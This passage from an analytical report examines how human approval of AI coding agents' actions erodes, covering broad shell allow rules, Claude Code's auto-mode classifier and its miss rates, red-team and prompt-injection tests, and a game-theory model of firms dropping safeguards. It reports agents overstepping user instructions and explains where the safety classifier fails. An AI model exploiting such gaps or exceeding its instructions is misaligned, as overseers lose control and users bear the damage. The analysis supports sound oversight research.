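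This was only one company, with unlimited AI budgets and a public target based on the number of merged changes, regardless of how thoroughly they were reviewed. Reviewers elsewhere report similar pressure. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 respondents said more pull requests had needed review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI in open-source projects were closed without explicit review.

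### Drift without a decision

A firm's checks can weaken without the firm calculating anything. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, describes how this happens in hazardous industries. He pictures the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries: bankruptcy, unacceptable workload and unsafe work. People constantly try small variations in how they work. Management rewards the cheaper ones and workers prefer the easier ones, so over time, working practice moves away from bankruptcy and overwork and towards the limit of safety.

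People often can't see that limit. A hazardous system usually has several defences, so breaking one has no visible effect as long as the others hold. Whether one person can safely skip a precaution therefore depends on which precautions other people have skipped. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. People in separate departments had made decisions about loads, passenger numbers, schedules and docking to save money or time, and none of them could see how these decisions combined.

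The decision rule can go wrong in the same way. Suppose two teams each run a check on an agent's actions, each check independently catches half of the harmful ones, and each costs $1.50 per action. With both in place, $1.25 of the agent's $5 of expected harm per action gets through. Either team could correctly calculate that dropping only its own check would save $1.50 and add $1.25 of harm. If both drop their checks, the firm saves $3 but adds $3.75 of harm.

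Rasmussen drew on accident investigations, so the drift ended badly in all his cases. We can't learn from them how often drift stops in time or how quickly it proceeds. He preferred to make the boundary visible and let people practise working near it, which he thought could be both safer and more efficient than a wide margin that erodes unpredictably. People tend to use up a larger safety margin by working faster or taking more risks, and safety campaigns help only while someone keeps them going. For an approval step, making the boundary visible would mean measuring how many planted errors reviewers catch and showing the result to whoever decides whether to keep the step.

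### Moving, batching and sampling review

Instead of dropping review, a firm could review work after the agent has acted, so that the agent never waits. This protects people only if the firm can still undo the action when the reviewer reaches it. It works for a code change in a separate copy of a project, but not for an email sent to a customer. The firm would also still need more than one reviewer for the fast agent, because its 80 jobs a day would take 800 minutes to review and an eight-hour day has 480.

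So the firm also has to choose which actions people review. According to Vorwerck, before Anthropic released auto mode, the engineer at Nuro had built a tool that automatically approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person. Suppose software in the earlier example flags 1% of actions, including half of the harmful ones. One in 200 flagged actions is then harmful, and a review by the average reviewer is worth $34 instead of $0.68. The firm would keep such a check even if it bore only a small part of the loss from a harmful action.

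But the firm's interest in keeping the check doesn't ensure that the check prevents much harm. Reviewing only flagged actions at 13.6% detection prevents $0.34 of harm per action, averaged over all actions, which is half as much as reviewing everything. Detection would have to at least double to prevent as much harm as before. The firm could afford more careful review, since spending five minutes on each flagged action would cost $7.50, or 7.5 cents when spread over all actions. If this raised detection to 60%, it would prevent $1.50 of harm per action at less than a sixth of the original cost.

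Batching has a similar drawback. Suppose a person reviews ten related actions together for $1, or $0.10 per action, but detection falls to 5% because there is more to read at once. The check is still worth $0.25 per action, so the firm keeps it and saves money. Expected harm has nevertheless risen by $0.43 per action, so delegation has crept even though the approval step remains. The risk is realistic, since Yang and colleagues cite research in which larger code changes drew a lower proportion of useful review comments, and their AI reviewers also did worse on larger changes.

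Reviewing only a random sample of actions doesn't change the average cost or benefit of each review. If a review costs $0.50 and prevents $0.25 of harm, it still costs more than it saves when the firm does a tenth as many. But when a reviewer finds an error, the firm can correct the agent's instructions to prevent it from recurring. This works well for common errors. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and gets one in 100 wrong, an average reviewer who checks a tenth of the actions will catch at least one mistake on about three days in four. If only one action in 10,000 is harmful, the same reviewer will catch one about every ten weeks.

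Vorwerck's customers still keep some manual checks. A cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto weighed the time saved against how catastrophic a mistake would be, and he approves each step himself when an agent works on live infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people, and the Nuro engineer reads the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. Anthropic chose these customers to promote its product, so they may be more careful than most. They also keep these checks on work for which they would take the blame themselves, where one would expect checks to last.

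A firm has less reason to check an agent's actions when some of the losses fall on others, but cheaper review can partly offset this. If review costs $0.10 per action, even the firm that bears half the loss keeps a check worth $0.34 to it. But it still has too little reason to improve the check. Raising detection from 13.6% to 30% would prevent another $0.82 of harm per action, but the firm would save only $0.41, so it would turn down the improvement if it cost $0.60 per action.

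## How users widen an agent's permissions over time

Individual users set many of a coding agent's limits, often in the middle of a project. Anthropic's data on Claude Code show that people give the agent more freedom as they gain experience with it. Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy reported four changes.

| Measure | From | To | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | about 20% | over 40% | Users with fewer than 50 sessions; users with 750 |
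| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% | about 9% | Users with around 10 sessions; more experienced users |
| Length of the longest turns | under 25 minutes | over 45 minutes | October 2025; January 2026 |
| Interventions per session by Anthropic's own staff | 5.4 | 3.3 | August 2025; December 2025 |

A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn hardly changed, at about 45 seconds. The longest turns, those at the 99.9th percentile (which only one turn in a thousand exceeds), became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests that this was partly because its user base doubled between January and mid-February, and partly because people came back from the holidays to more tightly defined work.

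Even at 750 sessions, users fully auto-approved fewer than half of their sessions (just over 40%), according to the February study. But the other sessions may still contain few permission prompts, because allow rules remove many of them. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand, according to Anthropic's settings data. At some point, 62% had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. These figures measure different things from the February study, so they don't show whether auto-approval became more common between the two.

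### How one allow rule can permit almost anything

A coding agent does much of its work through a shell such as Bash, a program that runs other programs when someone types a command. In Claude Code, the rule `Bash(python:*)` lets the agent run any command that starts with "python".

Suppose an agent keeps asking to run the same test, `python test_refunds.py`, and the user stops the prompts by adding a rule that allows any Python command. Python is an interpreter that runs whatever code it receives, so the agent can now write and run a new script or put code directly into the command. That code can do almost anything the user's own account can do, including deleting files, sending data to another computer and starting programs the user has never approved.

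A rule that names the exact script is safer only if the agent can't change the script. An agent that can edit project files can rewrite `test_refunds.py` and run the new version under the same rule. Each permission looks modest by itself, since edits to a project are usually easy to undo and running a test is routine. Together, they let the agent run any code it can write, though a sandbox would still contain the damage.

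Such rules are common. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have interpreter rules that are "essentially equivalent in practice". It doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all active command-line users or only of those who have written a rule. In the first case, nearly everyone who wrote a rule gave the agent almost free use of the shell; in the second, about 24% of all users did. Anthropic says the share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. It considers these rules so broad that its automated approval mode ignores them.

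Settings files don't show whether people understood what they were granting, and *Let the Agent Do It?* gives some reason to doubt that they did. Of the 107 practitioners who answered its survey questions about permissions, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. Yet without a sandbox, an agent with an interpreter rule can read any file the user can read, including saved passwords. The survey and the settings files cover different samples, so we don't know how many people refuse to share sensitive data but have a setting that allows it. In the same survey, 56.1% said they would never grant root access, which gives full control of a machine. That limit should be more likely to hold, because an interpreter rule doesn't provide root access by itself.

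### What practitioners say about their decisions

The study drew on interviews with 18 software practitioners, held between June and August 2026, and a survey of 115. Of those who answered the permission questions, 33.6% said they had become less careful about requests over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. Another sometimes went straight to bypass mode. But 22.4% refused blanket permission and preferred to decide each time.

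People did take risk into account. Almost all (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access, and 82.2% were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment. They were also more careful with requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If people mostly loosen approval inside sandboxes, they may be replacing one safeguard with another, which isn't creep. However, these answers only show how people think they behave. Nearly half said they read requests carefully, and the testers who approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment might have said the same.

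Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, looked more directly for substitution, in which developers compensate for giving an agent more freedom by reviewing its actions more closely or using more safeguards. They surveyed 203 developers, most of whom used several companies' agents, and asked how independently they let agents work on 11 kinds of task, from planning to testing. The survey found no sign of either kind of compensation. Developers who gave agents more freedom more often approved actions without close review, and the amount of freedom they gave was unrelated to which safeguards they used.

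Developers who carefully reviewed their agents' code were only slightly more careful about the agents' actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. An agent can delete data or read a password without leaving any trace in the code, so code review alone would miss it.

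Two results in the same survey are harder to explain. Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident, or of a worrying practice, were more likely to approve actions without close review (70% against 43%). The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported more approval without close review than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action. They may rely on later tests that the survey did not capture, or knowing about a risk may do little to change how people respond to an approval prompt.

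The survey can't show that anyone changed over time, because it asked each person only once. Some of the link between freedom and careless approval may also come from people who give high ratings to every question.

### Trust, watching or creep

The usage data may show that agents have earned more freedom, which in the formula for the refund agent would mean that the chance of a wrong action had fallen. The best evidence for this comes from inside Anthropic, where Claude Code's success rate on the most difficult tasks doubled over the same months in which staff intervened less. But a success rate can miss damage. An agent that fixes a bug and deletes a colleague's work along the way may count as a success, while one that can't fix the bug only wastes an afternoon. Staff may also have intervened less because they were paying less attention.

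Anthropic argues that models can handle more autonomy than users give them. It cites an estimate by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed about half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours. That success rate is much too low to justify leaving an agent unchecked on anything important. Anthropic itself notes that the estimate and its own measurements aren't directly comparable.

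It also observes that the longest turns grew smoothly, without jumping when it released a new model. It takes this as a sign that users were gradually building trust and attempting more ambitious work. People may well need weeks to discover that a new model is better. But we would also see this smooth growth if people were relaxing their oversight out of habit.

People could instead base their trust in an agent on an explicit record. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a practitioner's proposal to let an agent take a type of action alone once people have approved about 95% of its requests unmodified. Irreversible actions would always need approval. No measurements support the 95% threshold, and Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, so an agent could meet it even if nobody read the prompts. To justify more freedom, the record would have to come from someone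 checking what the agent did.

Anthropic's preferred reading is that experienced users move from approving actions to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. The rise in interruptions supports this, since people can't interrupt an agent they have stopped watching. But the study reports averages for groups of users, so the people who interrupt most often may be the ones who still approve actions manually, while those who auto-approve may have stopped watching.

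Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). The next most common reason was that Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Users also interrupted because they had received enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their requirements. None of these reasons is plainly about preventing harm, though some corrections may have prevented it. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers said they stepped in when an agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and only 34% when it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

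Watching an agent also leaves less time to react than approving each action. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a follow-up study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that each prompt led to about ten actions on average. If a typical turn lasts 45 seconds, the agent acts roughly every four or five seconds. Someone watching can stop an agent that has spent a minute on the wrong approach, but will rarely be quick enough to stop a single destructive command.

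Claude also stops to ask questions more often than users interrupt it, and it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic counts this as a form of oversight. It helps when the model detects its own uncertainty, but not when the model is confident and wrong.

Creep seems the most likely explanation for the interpreter rules, at least where no sandbox contains the agent. The rule lets dangerous commands run without approval along with harmless ones, and the user hasn't measured anything or added another safeguard. The added harm may still be small, because many of these users had probably already stopped reading the prompts. In Anthropic's tester study, people who had seen 50 or more prompts caught about 5% of dangerous commands. If such a user turns approval off, the share of dangerous commands that get through rises from 95% to 100%, so expected harm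 per action rises by only about 5%. For someone who would have caught 17%, it rises by about 20%.

### What else could explain the trend

Experienced users may have differed from other users from the start. The auto-approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day, including weekends. Most people who try a coding agent don't use it that much.

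This alone could produce the whole increase. Suppose a fifth of new users are enthusiasts who auto-approve 40% of their sessions from the first day, and everyone else auto-approves 15%. The average for new users is then 20%. If only the enthusiasts ever reach 750 sessions, the average there is 40%, even though no user has started auto-approving more often. Such differences between users are plausible. In Wu and colleagues' survey, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much freedom agents received, compared with 2.1% for differences between types of task. Anthropic could settle the question by following the same accounts from their first session to their 750th.

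Claude Code's default settings at the time add to the problem. They required new users to approve each action, so someone who had wanted full auto-approval all along would look in the data like a cautious beginner who learned to trust the agent.

Growth in the user base could instead hide a rise in the freedom users grant. Newcomers tend to grant less, so many of them joining at once lowers the average even if every existing user is granting more. The stable median turn therefore doesn't show that individual users' habits were stable.

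Anthropic's follow-up study also found that the work changed. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026, while the share spent operating software, such as deploying and configuring it, rose from 14% to 21%. Harder tasks need more human input, which might explain some of the extra interruptions. Mistakes in operating software can affect customers immediately, whereas review may still catch a mistake in new code. Expected harm could therefore have risen even among users who never changed a setting.

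Better models and better instructions can also lengthen an agent's runs. In the follow-up study, a prompt from an expert in the task led to about 12 actions, compared with about 5 for a novice. Some of the gap remained after Anthropic controlled for the type and value of the work, the month and the model family. An expert who gives precise instructions may get a longer run without giving up any control over the result.

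### Other vendors and other kinds of work

Nearly all the figures on how approval settings change with experience come from Anthropic, and mostly from programming. Its February sample of about a million tool calls was broader because it included customers' own agents, but almost half the calls were still for software engineering. Most calls appeared to have a safeguard and a person involved. Human involvement was less common on complex tasks (67% of calls) than on the simplest (87%), perhaps because approving every step becomes impractical when there are many. Only 0.8% of calls appeared irreversible, but that is about 8,000 actions in the sample. The sample covers a single point in time, so it can't show whether these shares were rising or falling.

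*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) provides evidence from more than one vendor. Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 tools that developers had published through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that change something, such as by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. General-purpose tools, such as those that control a whole browser, rose from 41% to 50%. The number of MCP servers (packages of tools) that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

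These figures suggest that agents are gaining access to more powerful tools, but they don't show whether anyone has to approve how agents use them. A tool can be downloaded without an agent ever using it, and Stein warns that the data may mostly reflect what developers were trying out. He also cites a survey of practitioners in which 68% restricted their agents, typically to no more than ten steps before a person intervened. Developers may therefore be giving agents more powerful tools while still limiting how long they can work alone.

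There is much less data on finance, health care and customer service. In Stein's data, servers for business management, finance and customer service together accounted for only 5% of downloads, and health care was among the remaining categories, which totalled about 1%. The medical tools handled tasks such as processing images, not authorising prescriptions. Anthropic's February study rated the autonomy of groups of tool calls on a scale from 1 to 10. Retrieving patient records scored 3.2 and trading cryptocurrency scored 7.7, but the study's data didn't show whether the trades were real.

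None of this shows how often banks, hospitals or call centres let an agent act without approval, or whether that is becoming more common. Comparable records of approval settings from OpenAI, Google or Microsoft are hard to find. Anthropic expects trust may grow more slowly in law, medicine and finance, because checking an agent's work there takes more effort than running a test on code. But that effort also makes review more expensive, which gives firms a stronger reason to drop it.

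Researchers could get some independent evidence from public code. As *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) points out, some configuration files in software projects list actions an agent may take autonomously. A project's history records each change to such a file, so researchers could see when the project's permissions widened, whichever company made the agent. They would miss private projects and settings that developers keep on their own machines, and they would still need incident records to learn whether the wider permissions did any harm.

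## When software replaces the human approver

A firm that finds human approval too slow can have software approve actions instead of removing the approval step. In automated approval, the agent proposes an action and a classifier judges whether it is safe. The classifier here is a language model with a list of rules. Actions it judges safe run immediately. If it blocks an action, the agent must find another way, and after repeated blocks a person takes over again. Anthropic's version, Claude Code's auto mode, went from an optional preview to the normal setting in about six months.

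### How auto mode decides

In auto mode, Claude Code first applies the user's own rules, so it always refuses a command that the user has banned. It then lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder without a check, because people can review and undo those edits with version control. Nearly everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier.

The classifier works in two stages, as Anthropic explained in March 2026. A quick first pass answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model considers the same information again, reasoning step by step. On 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the first pass alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second pass cut this to 0.4%. But the second pass also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%, on 52 real cases in which Claude had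 overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

Anthropic therefore accepted more missed dangers in return for fewer needless interruptions. A user who clicks through prompts makes a similar trade, but here Anthropic makes it for all its users.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the contents of files and web pages, which might contain hostile instructions. A separate check scans the files and pages before the agent reads them. As a result, the classifier sometimes lacks context. If an agent tries to cancel a particular job on a shared computer, the classifier may be unable to tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

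After auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, it pauses and the permission prompts return. The user may have been away for hours and now has to judge an action that the software classified as dangerous. Bainbridge's plant operators faced the same problem when they had to take over from automation. Approving the action also restarts auto mode, which gives the user a reason to say yes.

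Users can also set limits in ordinary language. If someone writes "don't push", the classifier blocks attempts to send code to the shared repository. But it rereads that instruction from the conversation each time, so the instruction can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation. In its documentation, Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a guarantee.

### From optional preview to default

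Until March 2026, Claude Code by default asked for approval of every file change and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* then introduced auto mode as a research preview for the Team plan. It called the feature a safer alternative to bypass mode but still recommended using it in isolated environments. An administrator had to allow the feature first, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026).

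Anthropic offered auto mode on the Pro plan in May. In early June, customers who use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud became able to switch it on (Anthropic, 2026). On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on three plans (Hall, *PSA*, 2026). Enterprise and cloud customers still had to opt in, but Anthropic planned to change their default within about a month, and its release notes date the change to late September.

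| Date in 2026 | Who starts in auto mode without choosing it |
|---|---|
| 14 August | Claude Code users on Pro, Max and Team plans |
| 25 September | People who use Claude Code interactively through another company's cloud, or with usage reporting off |
| 28 September | Everyone else who uses it interactively in a terminal or the VS Code editor, including on Enterprise plans |
| 29 September | Some scripts that run Claude Code with nobody present |
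| 16 October | Those scripts go back to manual approval |
| Late October | Users of most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans (announced on 22 October) |
| 4 November | New hosted agents that developers create with Anthropic's setup assistant |

The October reversal made those scripts much stricter. Because no one is there to give permission, a script under manual approval can't take any action that needs it, unless the developer has written a rule or program to approve that action.

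Enterprise administrators can set a different default or turn auto mode off. Users in organisations with Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still start in manual approval but can switch modes. Anthropic said it would email Enterprise administrators before changing the default for the Claude apps.

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Merges Claude Chat and Cowork for Enterprise Users* (2026) reports that a combined product for enterprise customers was due to switch on by default on 16 November, allowing an ordinary chat to turn into agent work in a sealed cloud environment. In IMDA's terms, this widens the agents' action-space, or what they can do, whereas auto mode widens their autonomy.

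### Users who never choose

Vonk (2026), in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, writes that he had moved his own work to auto mode by June, knowing what it did. He points out that a default also applies to people who never thought about it. They had been approving commands by hand only because that was Anthropic's default, and they stopped in August because Anthropic changed it.

The first time Claude Code starts someone in auto mode by default, it shows a notice, which in a terminal appears once at the top of the session. Users who had saved another default keep it, though Anthropic may ask them once whether they want to switch. The effect of the change therefore depends on how someone worked before. The table uses the catch rates from Anthropic's tester study (13.6% for people and 89% for auto mode) and an invented 95% for a careful reader.

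| User before the change | Mode afterwards | Dangerous commands that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Never chose a mode, clicks through prompts | Auto | Falls from 86% to 11% |
| Never chose a mode, reads every prompt | Auto | Rises from 5% to 11% |
| Saved bypass mode as the default | Bypass, unless the user accepts the offer | Stays at 100% |

In March, Anthropic had said auto mode was meant for people who bypassed approval, and for work where careful approval wasn't worth the trouble. Yet a new default affects people who had never changed the setting, including any who were reading the approval prompts, while those who had deliberately saved bypass mode stay in it.

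A user who knows that manual approval exists can return to it with one keystroke. But in manual mode, many of Claude Code's shell-command prompts include an option to approve the command and switch to auto mode. When Claude presents a plan, one of the options for accepting it also starts auto mode.

Sometimes an employer makes the choice, as when Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode as the default for all 550 of its employees. After changes like these, a rise in auto mode sessions no longer shows that users trust the agent more, so researchers can't interpret usage figures from before and after August 2026 the same way.

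### Other coding and browser agents

By July 2026, OpenAI's coding agent Codex had a similar feature, an Auto-review mode in which software assesses the agent's actions. OpenAI released a new version of it around the end of that month. Codex's Full Access mode is the nearest equivalent of Claude Code's bypass mode.

Anthropic's browser agent, Claude for Chrome, has three modes, which Anthropic's guide calls "Manually approve", "Automatically approve" and "Skip all approvals". "Skip all approvals" used to be called "Act without asking", and the new name makes it clearer that the user is giving up a safeguard. Automatic approval is the default when the browser agent runs in the side panel of Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. Michael and Roesner found that in mid-2026 ChatGPT's agent mode still offered no way to set permissions for its remote browser.

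Developers who build agents for others face the same choice. Since 4 November, Anthropic's setup assistant for hosted agents has set the agents' tools to automated approval unless the developer asks for them to "run without asking". Here the automated check is the more cautious option, because an agent on a server would otherwise probably run with no check.

### Is automated approval safer?

Anthropic compared manual approval with auto mode using real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged these sessions for review, and the accounts had agreed to this use of their data. A model rated each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of manually approved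 sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Auto mode also did better at every other severity level tested.

These percentages count only flagged sessions, so they depend on what triggers a flag. Suppose that each mode had 10,000 sessions and 63 cases of serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions, the rate among them would be 6.3%. If they flagged 2,625 auto mode sessions, perhaps because blocked actions also trigger flags, the rate would be 2.4%, even though serious harm was equally common in both modes. The percentages could also understate auto mode's advantage per action, because its sessions probably contain more actions.

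The two groups differed in other ways. Auto mode was optional at the time, so its users had chosen it, and it worked only with newer models, which may make fewer mistakes. In the "manually approved" sessions, allow rules let many shell commands run without a prompt, and some of the harm may have come from those commands. The comparison is still useful to a firm deciding what to do with its staff as they are, but it is weaker evidence of what manual approval can achieve when people read the prompts.

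Because the grader is a model, it counts only harm that a language model can detect, which is also the kind that the classifier is best at blocking. Harm that neither detects would be missing from both percentages. If it occurred in another 5% of sessions in each group, the true rates would be 11.3% and 7.4%, and auto mode's advantage would shrink from a factor of 2.6 to 1.5.

Anthropic also had outside testers from Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, spend two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about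 2% of those the old one had caught.

Across all the attacks, including those Anthropic had studied, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. If the unseen attacks also started at 12%, the reported changes imply that their miss rate fell to nearly 8%, so most of the improvement carried over to new attacks. Anthropic warns that the figures don't predict the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

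Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Trajectory Labs ran each of 72 scenarios ten times for every combination of model and mode.

| Agent and mode | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode (three models) | 0% |
| Claude Code, bypass mode (average of latest models) | 0.09% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review | 5.83% |
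| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, Full Access | 19.03% |

Anthropic presents this as evidence for auto mode, but nearly every attack on Claude failed even in bypass mode, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop. The Codex figures are better evidence that automated approval works, because Auto-review cut successful attacks from about 137 to 42. The comparison between companies is less reliable. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection, which left out the safeguards in each company's browser extension, and OpenAI updated Auto-review before Anthropic published the results. The zero is also a less precise estimate than 720 independent attempts would give, because the attempts covered only 72 different scenarios.

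Both outside groups kept some or all of their attacks from Anthropic, which makes it unlikely that Anthropic tuned the classifier just to pass their tests. But Anthropic arranged both tests and published the results in its own product announcement. Gusto, a customer, found that auto mode had blocked something in roughly 10% of sessions since mid-May, but that figure doesn't show how often the blocks were right. A stronger test would randomly assign new accounts to manual approval or auto mode and have outside reviewers look for harm in a sample of all sessions, flagged or not.

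### Creep or substitution

By the formula for the refund agent, expected harm falls by 87% when a check catches 89% of wrong actions instead of 13.6%. The chance of a wrong action multiplied by the average loss would have to grow nearly eightfold to cancel that reduction. At the 83% catch rate that Anthropic measured on real cases, it would still have to grow about fivefold, though people might catch a larger or smaller share of wrong actions in those cases than the testers did in theirs. For someone who clicks through prompts, auto mode is therefore very likely a good substitution.

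Longer unattended runs could still increase the loss. Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, according to Vorwerck. An agent that misunderstands its task at 10 p.m. can build on the mistake until morning. Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working instead of asking clarifying questions, which Anthropic's February study had counted as a form of oversight. The flagged-session figures count harm per session, so they should reflect some of these effects, and they still favour auto mode. An eightfold increase seems unlikely for typical work, but it is easier to imagine for an agent with access to a live database.

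The classifier may also fail in the same cases as the agent. The default classifier is Claude Sonnet 5, and if that isn't available, Claude Code may use the same model that runs the agent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user said as permission. "Clean up the PR", for example, doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. An overeager agent makes the same mistake, so the classifier is least reliable in the cases where it is most needed. The person who wrote the instruction knows what they meant by it, which gives them an advantage over any classifier if they read the approval prompt.

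A weakness in the classifier also affects every user at once, whereas human reviewers, even when tired, miss different things. But Anthropic can fix the weakness for everyone, and it can turn auto mode off remotely. Anthropic has less reason to be strict than a customer might want, because needless blocks annoy customers every day, while the customer bears most of the damage from a missed danger. However, a widely reported disaster would hurt sales of both the agent and the classifier.

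Automated approval can't replace a person who knows what the agent did. Someone who skims 50 prompts still has a rough idea of which systems the agent touched. The engineer at Nuro who left an agent running overnight came back to three pull requests, which would not show whether the agent had, for instance, read a password along the way. Software may take over the review of pull requests too. Auto mode normally stops Claude from merging a pull request that no person has approved. But Anthropic now also offers Claude Approvals, which lets teams write rules for which code changes software may approve, according to COINTURK's *Anthropic’ten iki yeni adım*. A team that uses both could release code without anyone seeing the commands or the resulting code.

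The new default may well be delegation creep for people who read every prompt, especially if they work on systems where mistakes are hard to undo. Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes by hand offers them limited protection, because the default applies to high-stakes sessions too and users have to remember to switch to manual review.

Auto mode's rules have also changed since its launch. Anthropic has added many prohibitions, such as one on weakening tests that protect a program's security, but it has relaxed other limits. In March, the classifier blocked agents from pushing code straight to a project's main branch, and an unattended run ended after repeated blocks. By November, auto mode allowed such pushes by default, although the classifier still checked their contents, and an unattended agent could keep working no matter how many times it had been blocked. The published tests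 measure how much the classifier catches, but not how these two changes affect risk. Many projects separately protect their main branch, which may make the first change harmless for them, but a team without that protection must now write a rule if it wants a person to approve each push.

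## How rivalry between firms acts on safeguards

Anthropic and OpenAI sell competing coding agents, and customers who tire of one agent's approval prompts can switch to the other. A firm that drops a check may win customers from a rival that keeps it, because its agent is faster or cheaper. The value of a check to a firm therefore depends partly on what its rival does, which the earlier calculation of when a check is worth keeping left out.

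### A game with two firms

Suppose, using invented figures, that two firms each decide whether to keep a check on their agents. If both keep it, each earns 10. If only one drops it, that firm earns 13 and the other earns 6. If both drop it, neither has an advantage, so each earns 10 again. A firm that drops the check also loses *h*, its internalised harm, meaning the part of the harm that it bears itself. Earlier, *h* stood for expected harm per refund.

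| | Rival keeps the check | Rival drops the check |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps the check | 10 | 6 |
| Firm drops the check | 13 − *h* | 10 − *h* |

A firm that drops its check loses *h* whatever its rival does. Dropping the check also gains the firm 3 if the rival keeps its own, or saves it from losing 4 if the rival has dropped its own. The firm's best choice therefore changes at *h* = 3 and *h* = 4.

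| *h* | If the rival keeps | If the rival drops | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Keep 10, drop 11 | Keep 6, drop 8 | Drop, whatever the rival does |
| 3.5 | Keep 10, drop 9.5 | Keep 6, drop 6.5 | Do what the rival does |
| 5 | Keep 10, drop 8 | Keep 6, drop 5 | Keep, whatever the rival does |

At *h* = 2, both firms drop the check and earn 8 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had kept it. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to keep the check doesn't help, because each firm earns 1 more by breaking it. But a fine of more than 1 for dropping the check would make the promise worth keeping if the rival kept it too.

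At *h* = 3.5, a shared standard can be enough without any fine, because neither firm gains by being the only one to break it. The firms still have to trust each other. If a firm thinks its rival will keep the check with probability *q*, keeping earns it 6 + 4*q* on average and dropping earns it 10 − *h* + 3*q*. Keeping is better if

*q* > 4 − *h*

so at *h* = 3.5 the firm has to think it more likely than not that its rival will comply. At *h* = 3.1 it has to be more than 90% sure.

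One careless firm can undo such a standard. A start-up with few assets may have a low *h* because it can't lose more than it owns. If its *h* is 2, it drops the check whatever its rivals do, and a rival with an *h* of 3.5 then does better by dropping the check too. A rival with an *h* of 5 keeps the check but earns only 6, so it may lose much of the market to the start-up.

The middle case also depends on the assumption that a firm loses more by falling behind than it gains by getting ahead. If a firm that drops the safeguard alone instead gains 4, and one that keeps it alone loses 3, then a firm with an *h* between 3 and 4 does best by doing the opposite of its rival, and a shared standard without penalties no longer holds. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which presents the race to build human-level AI as a prisoner's dilemma in order to dispute it, includes a warning that only the order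 of its payoffs should be trusted, and the same caution applies here. The payoffs also leave out customers, who may benefit from faster agents, and outsiders, who bear the rest of the harm.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people match a rival's carelessness. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a two-player race. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe choices also raised the risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. In the fullest analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also took more risks, but this result lost statistical significance in a slightly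 different analysis.

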